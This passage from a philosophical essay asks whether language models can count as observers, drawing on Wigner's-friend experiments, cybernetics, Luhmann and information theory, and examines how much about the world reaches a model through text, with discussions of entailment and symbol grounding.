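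Physicists have since turned the story into a test. Charlie, in a sealed laboratory, and Bob, far away, each receive one of two entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated. Charlie measures his particle. Alice, who controls the laboratory from outside, then chooses at random whether to ask Charlie for his result and adopt it as her own, or to reverse everything that happened in the laboratory, including his memory of the result, and measure the particle in a different way. Bob also picks one of two measurements. Every result is +1 or −1.

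Suppose that Charlie's result is an absolute fact even in the runs where Alice erases it. Suppose too that a random choice is not correlated with any relevant event that a signal from it couldn't reach. Then the results must obey

$$-\langle A_1B_1\rangle+\langle A_1B_2\rangle-\langle A_2B_1\rangle-\langle A_2B_2\rangle-2\le 0$$

where $\langle A_xB_y\rangle$ is the average product of Alice's and Bob's results when Alice picks option x and Bob picks option y. Quantum theory predicts that the left side can reach $2\sqrt{2}-2$, or about 0.83.

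An earlier experiment violated limits of this kind with the path of a single photon in the role of Charlie. Anyone who doubts that a photon's path can observe anything can keep both assumptions. Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, therefore propose a friend that is harder to dismiss as an observer, a human-level AI on a quantum computer called QUALL-E. They use an AI because a program on a quantum computer can in principle run backwards, while nobody knows how to reverse a human being.

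They treat having thoughts as sufficient for being an observer, and avoid the word "consciousness" because thoughts seem easier to identify and less controversial. They use an assumption they call Friendliness to determine who has thoughts. In the wording of *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024), an independent party has thoughts if it shows cognitive ability "at least on par with my own", and any thoughts it communicates are as real as mine.

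A strong current language model arguably shows such ability, at least in writing. The quantum computer is the greater obstacle. *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024) cites an estimate that it would need about 10¹⁹ error-corrected qubits, its basic units, to perform 10¹⁴ successive operations. Laux and Cavalcanti instead ran very simple agents, with one or two qubits of memory, on an IBM quantum computer. The simplest switched a device on or off according to what it had recorded. The most elaborate used a first result to decide how much to bet on a second.

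All of these agents broke the limit, with values from 0.465 for the simplest down to 0.306 for the betting agent. Hardware noise can explain the decline, though the data don't rule out an effect of the agents' complexity. The experimenters had worked out the betting policy beforehand, so the betting agent was much closer to a thermostat than to QUALL-E. *Building a human-like observer using deep learning* (2024) simulates the experiment with a deep-learning system in it.

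Even a successful run with QUALL-E would not prove that an AI can observe, because the argument assumes this from the start. The argument is a no-go theorem, which Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, describe as a proof that a set of assumptions conflicts with a theory's predictions, so that at least one assumption must be rejected. Physicists could respond by rejecting Friendliness. Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, doubts that human-level ability is enough to justify Friendliness and suggests that justifying it requires consciousness. Kent also thinks the proof needs a stronger assumption, one that rules out changes in the number of thinking agents between phases of the experiment. Anyone who follows Bohr in holding that an observation requires a permanent mark can deny that QUALL-E observed anything in the runs where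 Alice erases its memory.

QUALL-E would have a particle to measure, whereas a text-only model would have only reports of rain, even if its thoughts about rain were equally good.

### Feedback, distinctions and self-production

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines, places observation in a loop of sensing and acting. Elshatlawy and colleagues define a minimal observer as

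$$O=(X,Y,Z,f,g,\mathcal{B})$$

where X is a set of internal states, Y the inputs and Z the outputs. The function f updates the state in response to an input, g chooses an output, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the boundary between the system and its environment. The outputs must also change the environment in a way that affects later inputs. A thermostat qualifies, since it turns on a heater that warms the air it senses. An electron does not, because it has no internal mechanism that updates in response to measured input. An ordinary camera pointed at the rain also fails, since photographing the rain does not affect what the camera records next.

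A model in conversation meets the feedback condition, because the user's next message depends on the model's last answer. A model in pretraining does not meet it, because a bad prediction changes the weights but not the next page of training text. Yet the same paper says that a network adjusting its weights "observes" the mismatch between its outputs and its targets. The feedback condition is probably too strict for observation in general, since it would also rule out Davis's tank, which had no effect on the sun.

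The sociologist Niklas Luhmann defined observing as drawing a distinction and indicating one side of it, without reference to the senses. When the keeper writes "rain", the entry distinguishes rain from all other possible weather. An observer cannot examine a distinction while using it, a limit Luhmann called the observer's blind spot. Someone else can examine it, perhaps by noticing that this keeper never writes "drizzle". This is second-order observation, Luhmann's term for observing how someone observes.

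By the short definition, a language model observes every time it produces a token. Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, describe the final step of text generation as a distinction between plausible and implausible continuations. But they note that an immune system also distinguishes the body's own cells from invaders, without observing itself do so. In their view, to make sense of anything, a system must be able to apply the distinction between itself and its environment to its own operations, which Luhmann called re-entry. They are highly sceptical that language models can do this or ever will, though they don't rule it out.

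When a model writes "Is this step correct?", the question can begin a check that finds a real mistake, even if it is also the most plausible continuation. The argument that the model is only producing a plausible continuation is therefore weak.

Zönnchen and colleagues have a stronger argument about self-production, or autopoiesis, a concept that Luhmann took from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A living cell makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. They call a working neural network allopoietic because people build it and it cannot reproduce its own components. Models now write software, some of it for training other models, but a running model does not make the chips or the weights it runs on.

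Elena Esposito, another sociologist, argues that a machine can take part in communication without making sense of anything. In Zönnchen and colleagues' summary of her idea of "artificial communication", users find the machine's replies unpredictable, as they would a person's, but the replies draw on perspectives in the data it learned from. They compare the machine to a mirror, which shows people to themselves from a viewpoint outside them. On this account, the answer "yes, it rained" passes on a distinction the keeper drew. That seems right for a single log entry, but it fits less well if the model compares hundreds of logs and finds a storm pattern that none of the keepers noticed, because then no author drew the distinction first.

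### Aiello's argument for the model

In a 2026 preprint, Aiello argues that scientists already use "observer" to mean a system that performs inference over representational states and produces irreversible records, and that language models therefore qualify. Aiello separates measurement systems, computational observers and phenomenal observers, then divides computational observers into those that produce themselves and those whose boundaries someone else maintains. Aiello puts current language models in the second group.

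Aiello's research page lists four criteria for counting as an observer. The system must perform inference over representations with semantic structure, select among functionally distinct alternatives, do its processing internally, and have externally maintained boundaries. On the same page, Aiello invites enquiries about commercial licences, and according to the preprint, it is the theoretical foundation for three provisional US patent applications. These commercial interests make independent tests more desirable, but they don't affect whether the argument is valid.

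A thermostat meets most of the criteria. It selects between on and off, does so inside its case, and relies on somebody else to maintain the case. A camera that finds a face and focuses on it selects among more alternatives. Only the first criterion could exclude either device, so the argument depends on whether a model's internal states represent anything, and the other criteria do not help to show that. The fourth criterion, reliance on an outside maintainer, is an odd requirement for observers in general, since the maintainer fails it. It makes sense only for identifying observers that somebody else maintains.

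Aiello also tested six models on tasks involving abstraction, compositionality and ambiguous language, and they passed nearly all of them. This is evidence of skill with language, but a sceptic about representation could accept it without changing their view. In another experiment, a quantity called "path-KL" was positive in all 270 runs of text generation. Quantities of this kind usually measure how far a process differs from the same process run backwards, so a melting ice cube would also score above zero.

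The boldest claim is Aiello's Symmetry Principle, which says that any criterion that excludes artificial systems also excludes biological ones if applied consistently. It answers some familiar objections well. A critic who excludes a model because it receives only signals, never the world itself, would also have to exclude the keeper, whose brain receives only signals from nerves. A critic who objects that training shaped the model's responses has to explain why the keeper's upbringing doesn't matter in the same way.

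However, the principle is false as a universal claim. Jaeger (2023) contrasts living systems, which manufacture themselves and so can set their own goals, with algorithms, whose targets come from outside. Bacteria pass a test of self-manufacture, but current language models don't. Aiello uses a criterion of this kind in a paper on quantum measurement, which defines an observer as a "self-maintaining bounded system" whose persistence depends on how it processes its environment. That definition would exclude a model whose boundaries others maintain, but not a bacterium.

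Aiello could reply that self-maintenance only separates two kinds of observer. Self-maintenance might still matter to observation, because a bacterium that misreads a sugar gradient may starve and so has a stake in reading it correctly. But if surgeons had to replace the keeper's worn-out cells, the keeper would presumably still see the rain. Self-maintenance therefore seems better at explaining whose needs an observation serves than at explaining whether an observation took place.

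Some machines would also meet a requirement that observers have a body or a point of view. A robot can see the rain from one window and move to another, as the keeper can, and a fixed camera has a point of view even though it can't move. A text-only model has a point of view only on text, in that its prompt contains some passages and not others. A more principled difference is that dogs and cameras have an input that the weather affects without anyone describing it, while a text-only model usually has none. The petrol gauge and the log differ in the same way.

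### Which part would be the observer

It is also unclear what "the model" refers to when people say that it observes. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, argue that much of the literature assumes an answer to what makes something one language model but has no framework for counting them. The lighthouse example has at least three candidates for "the model".

The training process took in the words "noon, rain" and changed some weights in response, so it is the best candidate for the observer of the log's text. But it includes the software that adjusts the weights, it never answers users' questions, and it ended before anyone asked about the lighthouse.

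The stored weights are a file. While the file sits on a disk, it receives no input and does nothing, much like the keeper's log shut in a drawer, so copying it doesn't create any observers.

A running conversation has inputs, changing internal states and outputs, so it best fits the definitions from Hartle and from Elshatlawy and colleagues. But it can observe only its inputs. If nobody pastes in the log, the conversation never receives the keeper's words, and its answers come from weights that an earlier process changed.

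The keeper is one person who sees the rain, remembers it and reports it. With a language model, thousands of conversations can run from the same weights at once, and what one takes in does not normally reach the others. One could still treat training, weights and conversation as stages of a single observer, since the weights connect them causally, but it seems more natural to count the conversations as separate observers with a shared past. Each can observe its own prompt, but it inherits whatever training left in the weights.

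### What follows for consciousness

A conversation could be an observer in one of these weak senses without having experiences. Elshatlawy and colleagues count a thermostat as a minimal observer, and they say minimal observers do not have to be conscious. They mention that even a thermostat might be slightly conscious under integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much information a system integrates. But under that theory, the thermostat would be conscious because it integrates information, whether or not it counted as an observer. Aiello likewise leaves open whether language models are phenomenal observers.

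A language model that is not conscious could still be an observer in Hartle's or Fields's weak sense, because their definitions do not require consciousness. Pessoa's definition does, so it would exclude such a model.

Wigner's view is unusual because it might make consciousness detectable. If conscious beings end superpositions, a conscious QUALL-E should fail to break the limit that the simple agents broke. But noise could produce the same failure, and noise is also the most likely reason the betting agent scored lowest.

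## How much about the world gets through text

Information about the rain at the lighthouse can reach a text-only model through the keeper and the clerk, even if the model never observes the rain. Shannon's information theory provides a way to measure how much gets through. In this theory, a channel links a source with several possible states to a receiver whose state depends, more or less reliably, on the source's. The path from the weather through the log, the clerk's copy and the corpus to the model's weights is a series of such channels.

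### Measuring the loss

Suppose that rain and no rain at noon are equally likely. Someone who has not seen the log then has one bit of uncertainty about the weather. Shannon's general measure of uncertainty, the entropy of a source X, is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

If it rained at only one noon in ten, the entropy would be about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "dry" would usually be right. A report Y is informative to the extent that reading it lowers the uncertainty about X. The average reduction is the mutual information of X and Y,

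$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the report. Mutual information is zero if the report has nothing to do with the weather, and it equals $H(X)$ if the report always settles the question.

Now suppose that the keeper gets the weather wrong 10% of the time, equally often in each direction. A reader of the entry "rain" can be 90% sure of rain. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the entry carries about 0.53 bits. An error rate of one in ten costs almost half the information because nothing marks the wrong entries. If the clerk also miscopies 10% of entries, the copy matches the weather when neither of them made a mistake or when both did:

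$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

With its 18% error rate, the copy carries only about 0.32 bits. After ten such stages, less than a hundredth of a bit would be left.

*A Pluralist View about Information* (Lombardi, Fortin and Vanni, 2015) explains the two quantities Shannon's theory uses to describe an imperfect channel. Equivocation is information the source generates but the receiver never gets, such as the 0.47 bits here. Noise is information at the receiver that did not come from the source. Text contains a lot of this noise. The keeper's spelling, abbreviations and choice between "rain" and "wet" vary for reasons unrelated to the weather, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting them just as it does for predicting the rain.

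### What later stages cannot add

If a later stage depends on the event only through an earlier one, it cannot hold more information about the event than the earlier stage does. This is the data processing inequality. For a chain X → Y → Z, such as weather, log and copy, it states that

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

The proof splits the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways, as $I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y)$ and as $I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z)$. The term $I(X;Z \mid Y)$ is zero because the copy adds nothing about the weather for someone who already has the log. Since $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ cannot be negative, $I(X;Y)$ is at least as large as $I(X;Z)$.

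So a bigger network or longer training cannot recover information about the rain that is missing from the corpus. But the bound depends on the whole corpus, not just the keeper's log. If a ship's captain also wrote about that noon, and a newspaper reported that the village fête had moved indoors, the corpus may contain more information about the rain than the log does. A finished model also receives information from outside the corpus, through prompts and the judgments of human raters, so its bound has to include those too.

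The inequality also covers information that nobody can yet use. A century of tide readings contains patterns that take a lot of calculation to find. The calculation adds no information about the sea in Shannon's sense, but it can turn the readings into a forecast. The inequality therefore does not rule out a model discovering something in old logs that none of the keepers noticed.

Mutual information also doesn't require that the event caused the report. A log that contains only barometer readings carries information about rain, even though the rain did not move the barometer, because the state of the atmosphere affects both. According to Lombardi and colleagues, whether information has *passed* from the rain to the log depends on how one interprets Shannon's mathematics. A physical interpretation requires a signal to travel from one to the other, while an epistemic interpretation requires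 only a lawful correlation that lets someone learn about one from the other.

The choice affects Shapere's account of observation because that account relies on the word "information". Suppose a device in the middle of a tube fires a particle towards either end, and a detector at the right-hand end stays silent. On the epistemic interpretation, the experimenter has observed that the particle went left, while on the physical one, the experimenter has observed only the right-hand end and inferred that the particle went left. So even a large amount of mutual information between the weather and a model's weights would not settle whether the model had observed the weather.

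### When reports agree

Combining reports can make up for their individual errors. If three witnesses each have a 10% error rate, make their mistakes independently, and all report rain, the probability of rain is

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.1^3} = \frac{0.729}{0.730} \approx 99.9\%$$

The calculation fails if the reports share a source. The table compares four ways a corpus could come to contain three reports of rain. The last column averages over all possible combinations of the three reports, including disagreements.

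| Where the three reports come from | Probability of rain if all three say "rain" | Information the three carry together |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent witnesses | 99.9% | 0.86 bits |
| Three exact copies of the keeper's log | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Three copies of the log, each with its own 10% of copying errors | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| Three exact copies of the clerk's copy | 82% | 0.32 bits |

Exact copies of a document add no information to it. Comparing copies with separate mistakes helps, since the majority usually shows what the log said, but no number of copies can correct the keeper's errors. In the last case, all three pages contain the clerk's errors as well as the keeper's. A reader who treated them as three independent records of the weather would be 99.9% sure of rain, when the evidence justifies only 82%.

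This is a problem for language models because, as O'Neill and colleagues found, varied restatements of a fact help a model retain it in its weights. Two dozen restatements of one log entry are still only one report, so the repetition that makes a model remember a statement may not be evidence that the statement is true.

### Dretske's stricter standard

Bits measure how much a report reveals and leave out what it reveals. The philosopher Fred Dretske, whose account of seeing came up earlier, wanted a theory of the second. There is no sensible average, he remarks, of the information that his grandmother had a stroke and the information that his daughter is getting married. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives this definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

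$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{while}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where k is what the receiver already knows. To someone who knows that a chess opponent's knight could have moved to only two squares, the news that it is not on one of them carries the information that it is on the other. To anyone else, it does not. The definition also rules out false information, which Dretske thinks is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

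Dretske requires a probability of exactly 1 partly so that information can pass along a chain. His "xerox principle" says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. In the lighthouse example, a threshold of 90% would violate this principle. The log would carry the information that it rained, and the clerk's copy would carry the information that the log says "rain", but the copy would not carry the information that it rained, because rain is only 82% probable given the copy. Dretske also doubts that a threshold below 1 could give knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, a person who draws one without looking does not know that it is red.

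By this standard the keeper's log does not carry the information that it rained, and hardly any other text carries information about what it describes. Suppes objects in *Probability and information* that scientific instruments don't meet the standard either. Particle counters always miss some particles and register some that were not there, but it would be absurd to say that an experiment using one conveyed no information. On the xerox principle, he thinks real copying introduces errors and we should expect information to decay along a chain, as it does in the example, from 0.53 to 0.32 bits.

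Dretske has a partial answer, which is to treat some possibilities as irrelevant. A doorbell can then carry the information that someone pressed the button, even though one can imagine a demon doing it. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, replies that many sources of error are too ordinary to ignore, such as children who ring the bell and run away. A keeper who fills in the log from memory is also too ordinary to ignore. An automatic gauge in good order might meet Dretske's standard if we ignore the possibilities he treats as irrelevant, but most of what people write would still fall short.

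Scarantino proposes instead that a signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state, given some background data. The amount is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(s \mid r)}{P(s)}$$

For the entry "rain" at the lighthouse, this is $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.85 bits. (It is more than 0.53 because it covers only the case where the keeper correctly recorded rain, while 0.53 is an average that includes mistakes.) At a desert station where it rains at one noon in a hundred, the same entry by an equally careless keeper would raise the probability of rain from 1% to about 8%, an increase of about 3 bits, though it probably did not rain. Scarantino therefore separates how much a signal supports a claim from how probable the claim is afterwards.

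On this account, almost all text carries information about the world, including fiction, since novelists tend to put storms where storms are common. That seems right, but it means a critic of language models can accept that the models contain information about the world without conceding much. A thermometer's bulb contains some too, and whether something *represents* what it carries information about is a further question.

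### What writers leave out, make up and repeat

The lighthouse calculation assumed that the keeper always wrote something and that errors were random, but real authors choose what to write about. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme used the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. The text they counted mentioned people murdering more often than breathing out. A system that treated frequency in text as frequency in life would wrongly rank murder as the more common event. The lighthouse log has the same bias on a small scale, because the keeper leaves out obvious facts, such as that the rain fell downwards.

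Some recent measurements concern what speakers leave out because their listeners can see it. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, divide the uncertainty about what a speaker means into two parts. If M is the meaning, U the words and C the context, then

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first part on the right is ambiguity that would remain even for someone who was there. The second is what being there would clear up. Together they limit how often anything computed from the words alone can identify the meaning. With $|\mathcal{M}|$ possible meanings, the probability p of being right satisfies

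$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. The limit applies to any network, however much text it has read.

Cheng and Cotterell tested this on about 905,000 short lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun if the listener can work it out, so someone may ask the equivalent of "have chewing gum?" About 20% of the lines had a dropped pronoun. Cheng and Cotterell estimated that no method could recover the right pronoun from an isolated line more than about 94% of the time. A simple rule that used the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85% of the time. Decoders trained on the internal activity of six models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, did little better. Three of those models had also been trained on images, but this did not help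 when the models were given only the words.

These results describe a single line on its own. Cheng and Cotterell count the preceding conversation as part of the context, and a text-only model can read that if someone supplies it. The ceiling would rise if the model had the whole script. A limit on working out what one speaker meant at one moment is also weak evidence of a limit on learning general facts, which a corpus may state in thousands of places. So it seems a mistake to conclude from the ceiling that a model trained on text must have a poor grasp of everything the text is about.

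A record can be biased without losing information. If the keeper of a weather log always wrote "dry" for rain and "rain" for dry, every entry would be wrong, but a reader who knew the habit could still work out the weather from each one. Likewise, if a keeper records every shower, a blank page shows that the day was dry. People who know that authors skip the obvious can allow for it, and a model could in principle learn to do the same from texts that spell things out, such as textbooks and books for small children. Information is permanently lost only where nobody has written it down and nothing else in the corpus implies it.

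People also write about things that are absent. A farmer's letters from a drought may mention rain in every paragraph, so counting the word would suggest wet weather. Fiction causes a similar problem, though there are usually clues. A novel has chapters and dialogue, while a log has dates and wind directions, and a model that uses such clues can tell fiction from factual records. The clues can be lost if someone quotes a paragraph from the novel on a web page without naming the source.

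Popular mistakes are probably the hardest distortion to undo. When people misremember independently, their mistakes tend to cancel out as a corpus grows. But if thousands of people have picked up the same false belief from each other, collecting more of their writing only makes the belief look better supported. To correct it, the corpus must include text based on independent evidence, and the model must have some way to tell that text from the rest.

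### What an ideal reader could recover

Several papers examine what a learner with unlimited computing power could learn from text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they take to involve a relation between language and something outside it. One reply is that text contains clues to its own meaning, because people tend to write what they think is true. For example, programs often include assertions, which state that two expressions have the same value, and programmers write assertions they expect to hold.

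In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examine how much a learner can get from such clues. Their learner never runs a program, but it can ask an oracle, an imaginary source of correct answers, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner has to give each expression an internal code, and the codes for any two expressions must be enough to tell whether the expressions are equal.

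The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals the target, and uses the position of the first match as the target's code. Since "2+6" and "8" are equal, they get the same code. But the code is arbitrary, so it shows which expressions have the same value but not necessarily what any of them refers to.

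If values can change with context, the learner may fail. The proof uses a family of languages that each contain a secret number M, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages print whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the oracle's answers show that n is less than M for every n the learner has tried. After any finite number of questions, the learner still cannot tell whether M is infinite or just above the largest n tried, so it will get some longer program wrong.

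This limit is real but narrow, because it depends on requiring the learner to be right about every program, however large its numbers. If n had a maximum, the learner could find out all it needed about M by repeatedly halving the range. Someone who had run a finite number of the programs and watched what they printed would also be unable to rule out an infinite M, so the limit does not come only from the lack of contact with the world. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold there.

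A more encouraging result concerns entailment. One sentence entails another if the second has to be true whenever the first is, as "it is raining heavily" entails "it is raining". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that under certain assumptions the probabilities of texts reveal which sentences entail which. In the simplest version, authors choose at random among all the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when

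$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

Here $p(xy)$ is the probability of a text that begins with x followed by y. An author who has written x believes x, and so might write it again. Authors who have written x are as likely to write y as to repeat x only if they all believe y.

Nobody writes like this, so the paper also considers authors who weigh how much a sentence would tell the reader against the effort of writing it, as the philosopher Paul Grice suggested that speakers do. For them, x entails y exactly when

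$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

where \$ marks the end of the text. The division cancels out the cost of writing y, which leaves only the question of whether y would have told the reader anything new after x.

The theorem assumes a model that knows the exact probability of every text, including very odd texts in which a sentence immediately repeats. Estimating these probabilities by counting would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 (2020) was trained on, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A network that generalises could need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will estimate the probabilities of the odd texts well.

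The theorem also assumes that authors are sincere but may be wrong. Merrill and colleagues allow for a corpus that mixes people with very different beliefs, such as the legendary Viking Ragnar Loðbrók and a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. They assume that each possible state of the world is one that some author might believe in. Without this assumption, the test could not distinguish shared opinions from meaning. If everyone who wrote about swans believed all swans were white, "it is a swan" would pass the test for entailing "it is white".

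In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) later tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The test picked out entailed sentences well above chance in several standard collections of sentence pairs, and it generally worked better with models that were better at predicting text. According to the theory, people avoid saying what already follows from what they have said, so an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation. In the models, it was usually a likely one. The predicted direction did hold for sentences where the entailment depended on "and" or "or".

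This is probably because people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues searched several kinds of text for sentences that followed from the five before them, and found rates from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news stories. The theory implies a rate well below 0.01%. So writers quite often state things their readers could have worked out, for instance when they explain or sum up, and this makes reporting bias a little less severe than it first appears.

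Together, these papers make it hard to argue that the statistics of text contain nothing about meaning. But entailment is a relation between sentences, so a model could represent that heavy rain entails rain without containing any information about whether it rained on 4 March.

### Hidden states and pooled senses

It is harder to work back from text to the state of the world than to go from one sentence to another. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, describe text as a partial projection of hidden states. When the world is in state s, people produce text x with probability $P(x \mid s)$, and a reader has to infer s from x. The same drizzle could lead to many different entries, and the entry "noon, rain" fits both a drizzle and a cloudburst, so the text does not determine the state. Alaswad and colleagues argue that more data may not fully solve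 this problem without further assumptions about which states are likely.

More data helps if different states of the world make different texts likely. A second log might mention that the gutters overflowed, which would rule out the drizzle. But no amount of data can distinguish two states that would produce the same texts with the same probabilities. For example, the physics papers written before Davis's experiment would presumably have been the same whether or not neutrinos changed type.

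Alaswad and colleagues also report an experiment with FLUX, a game that they specified entirely in written rules. They turned the rules into a simulator and trained game-playing programs in it, and these won about 79% of their games. Language models that played from text descriptions won about 11%. The comparison is uneven, because only the game-playing programs practised. It is also weak evidence that text leaves out too much, since the simulator itself came from the written rules. In this case the text held everything needed to play well, and what the language models lacked was a reliable way to use it. (Whether text can teach what would happen if someone intervened in the world is a separate problem.)

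The roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi is more optimistic about what text contains. *Collective predictive coding hypothesis* (Taniguchi, 2024) starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and corrects itself when it is wrong. Taniguchi extends this theory to a whole society, proposing that people develop a language that helps all of them predict what they will see, hear and feel, so the language comes to encode what many people have sensed.

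The mathematical model behind this is a naming game. Two agents look at the same object, and neither can see the other's internal state. One suggests a name, and the other accepts or rejects it depending on how well it fits its own perception. They then swap roles and repeat. Under the right acceptance rule, the names they settle on are distributed as if a single reasoner had combined both agents' observations. *Collective predictive coding as model of science* applies the idea to research, where experiments supply the observations and peer review is part of how scientists decide what to accept.

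Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, use the hypothesis to explain why language models seem to know so much about a world they have never sensed. People encode their experience in language, and a model trained on that language decodes it. Because the model has only the text, it can recover how things are related in people's experience, for example that drizzle is more like mist than hail, but not anyone's actual sensations. Taniguchi and colleagues call what the model learns a collective world model, and compare a corpus to a "fossil record" of a society's efforts to make sense of the world.

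The example of the three independent witnesses partly supports this hypothesis. Together they carried 0.86 bits about the rain, more than any one of them did, and a corpus pools text from millions of people. A text-only model could therefore end up with more information about the weather than any single keeper had. But both agents in the naming game look at the object, whereas most people who write about a distant storm or neutrinos have only read about them, so their texts repeat earlier reports instead of adding new observations. The hypothesis therefore works better for things that nearly everyone senses, such as rain, than for things that a few people observed and many repeated.

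Taniguchi and colleagues also claim that to predict language well, a model must develop an internal structure that mirrors the one in people's minds. The data processing inequality does not support this, because it sets only an upper limit on what the model can contain. To predict well, a model does have to pick up whatever affects the wording, but different internal structures might predict the same words equally well. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for the hypothesis is limited. Getting more would require comparing a model's internal structure with how people's concepts are organised.

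## How an internal state could be about the world

A puddle carries information about recent rain, but it does not represent rain and cannot be wrong about it. If a model's internal states represent rain, they must have something a puddle lacks. Philosophers have proposed several candidates for what this is, many of them in reply to the objection that a system with access only to text cannot represent anything beyond it.

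### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unfamiliar words, in what Harnad calls a merry-go-round. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way. A program that handles symbols purely by their shapes is in the same position as that first-language learner, and its symbols have meaning only for the people who read them. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols could have meaning for the system itself.

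Harnad's solution is to tie some words to the senses. A learner first forms "iconic representations", which copy the patterns that objects cast on the senses and let the learner tell two horses apart. "Categorical representations" keep only the features that separate horses from everything else, so the learner can identify an animal as a horse. Once some words name such categories, the learner can acquire others from descriptions. For example, someone who can pick out clouds and the ground can learn what fog is from the description "a cloud touching the ground". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, treats a dictionary as a network of words and examines how many a reader must already know to learn the rest from definitions, whereas a text-only model starts with no words tied to the senses.

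Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the symbol grounding problem also arises for language models, even though these models do not follow explicit rules for symbols. Their vectors are not arbitrary in the way the shapes of words are, since words with similar uses get similar vectors. But a vector's position relates it to other vectors, and this no more obviously connects it to the world than a definition connects a word to the world.

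Bender and Koller make the same point about conversation with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers in the other's place. Nothing connects the octopus's signal for "coconut" with coconuts, so its messages seem to have meaning only for the person who reads them.

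Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current language models often answer such questions plausibly, and in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the switch. The thought experiment therefore no longer supports a prediction about what a text-only system will get wrong, but it leaves the intuition that the octopus's word "coconut" is not about coconuts, however good its advice is.

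### Five relations called "grounding"

Researchers use "grounding" for several different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, which the table illustrates with the word "rain".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Rain" and the rain itself |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations from the senses or movement | "Rain" and the keeper's memory of how rain looks and feels |
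| Relational | A word and other words | "Rain" and "wet", "cloud" or "drizzle" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' ways of using a word | The keeper and the clerk settle whether drizzle counts as "rain" |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of facts | "Rain" and a database of weather records |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four connect one representation with another. A weather database helps only if its entries are already about the weather, and agreement between the keeper and the clerk helps only if their thoughts are already about rain. They allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences people draw with them. A text-only model could have the full meaning of "and".

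The senses are a more surprising entry on this list, because a memory of how rain looks seems to be about rain if anything is. But the memory is also an internal state, and something has to make it a memory of rain rather than of a garden sprinkler. Harnad partly agrees. He regards the link between a sensory copy and its object as purely causal and therefore unproblematic, but says the copy doesn't mean the object any more than a camera's image does. If the causal link is what matters, it could also run through other people's writing. The senses do add the ability to recognise things, which the octopus would lack if a coconut floated past. Whether a word can refer without that ability is a separate question.

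### What gives a state its content

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their conditions from theories of content, which try to explain how a brain state can be about something. These theories differ in detail but largely agree on what this requires.

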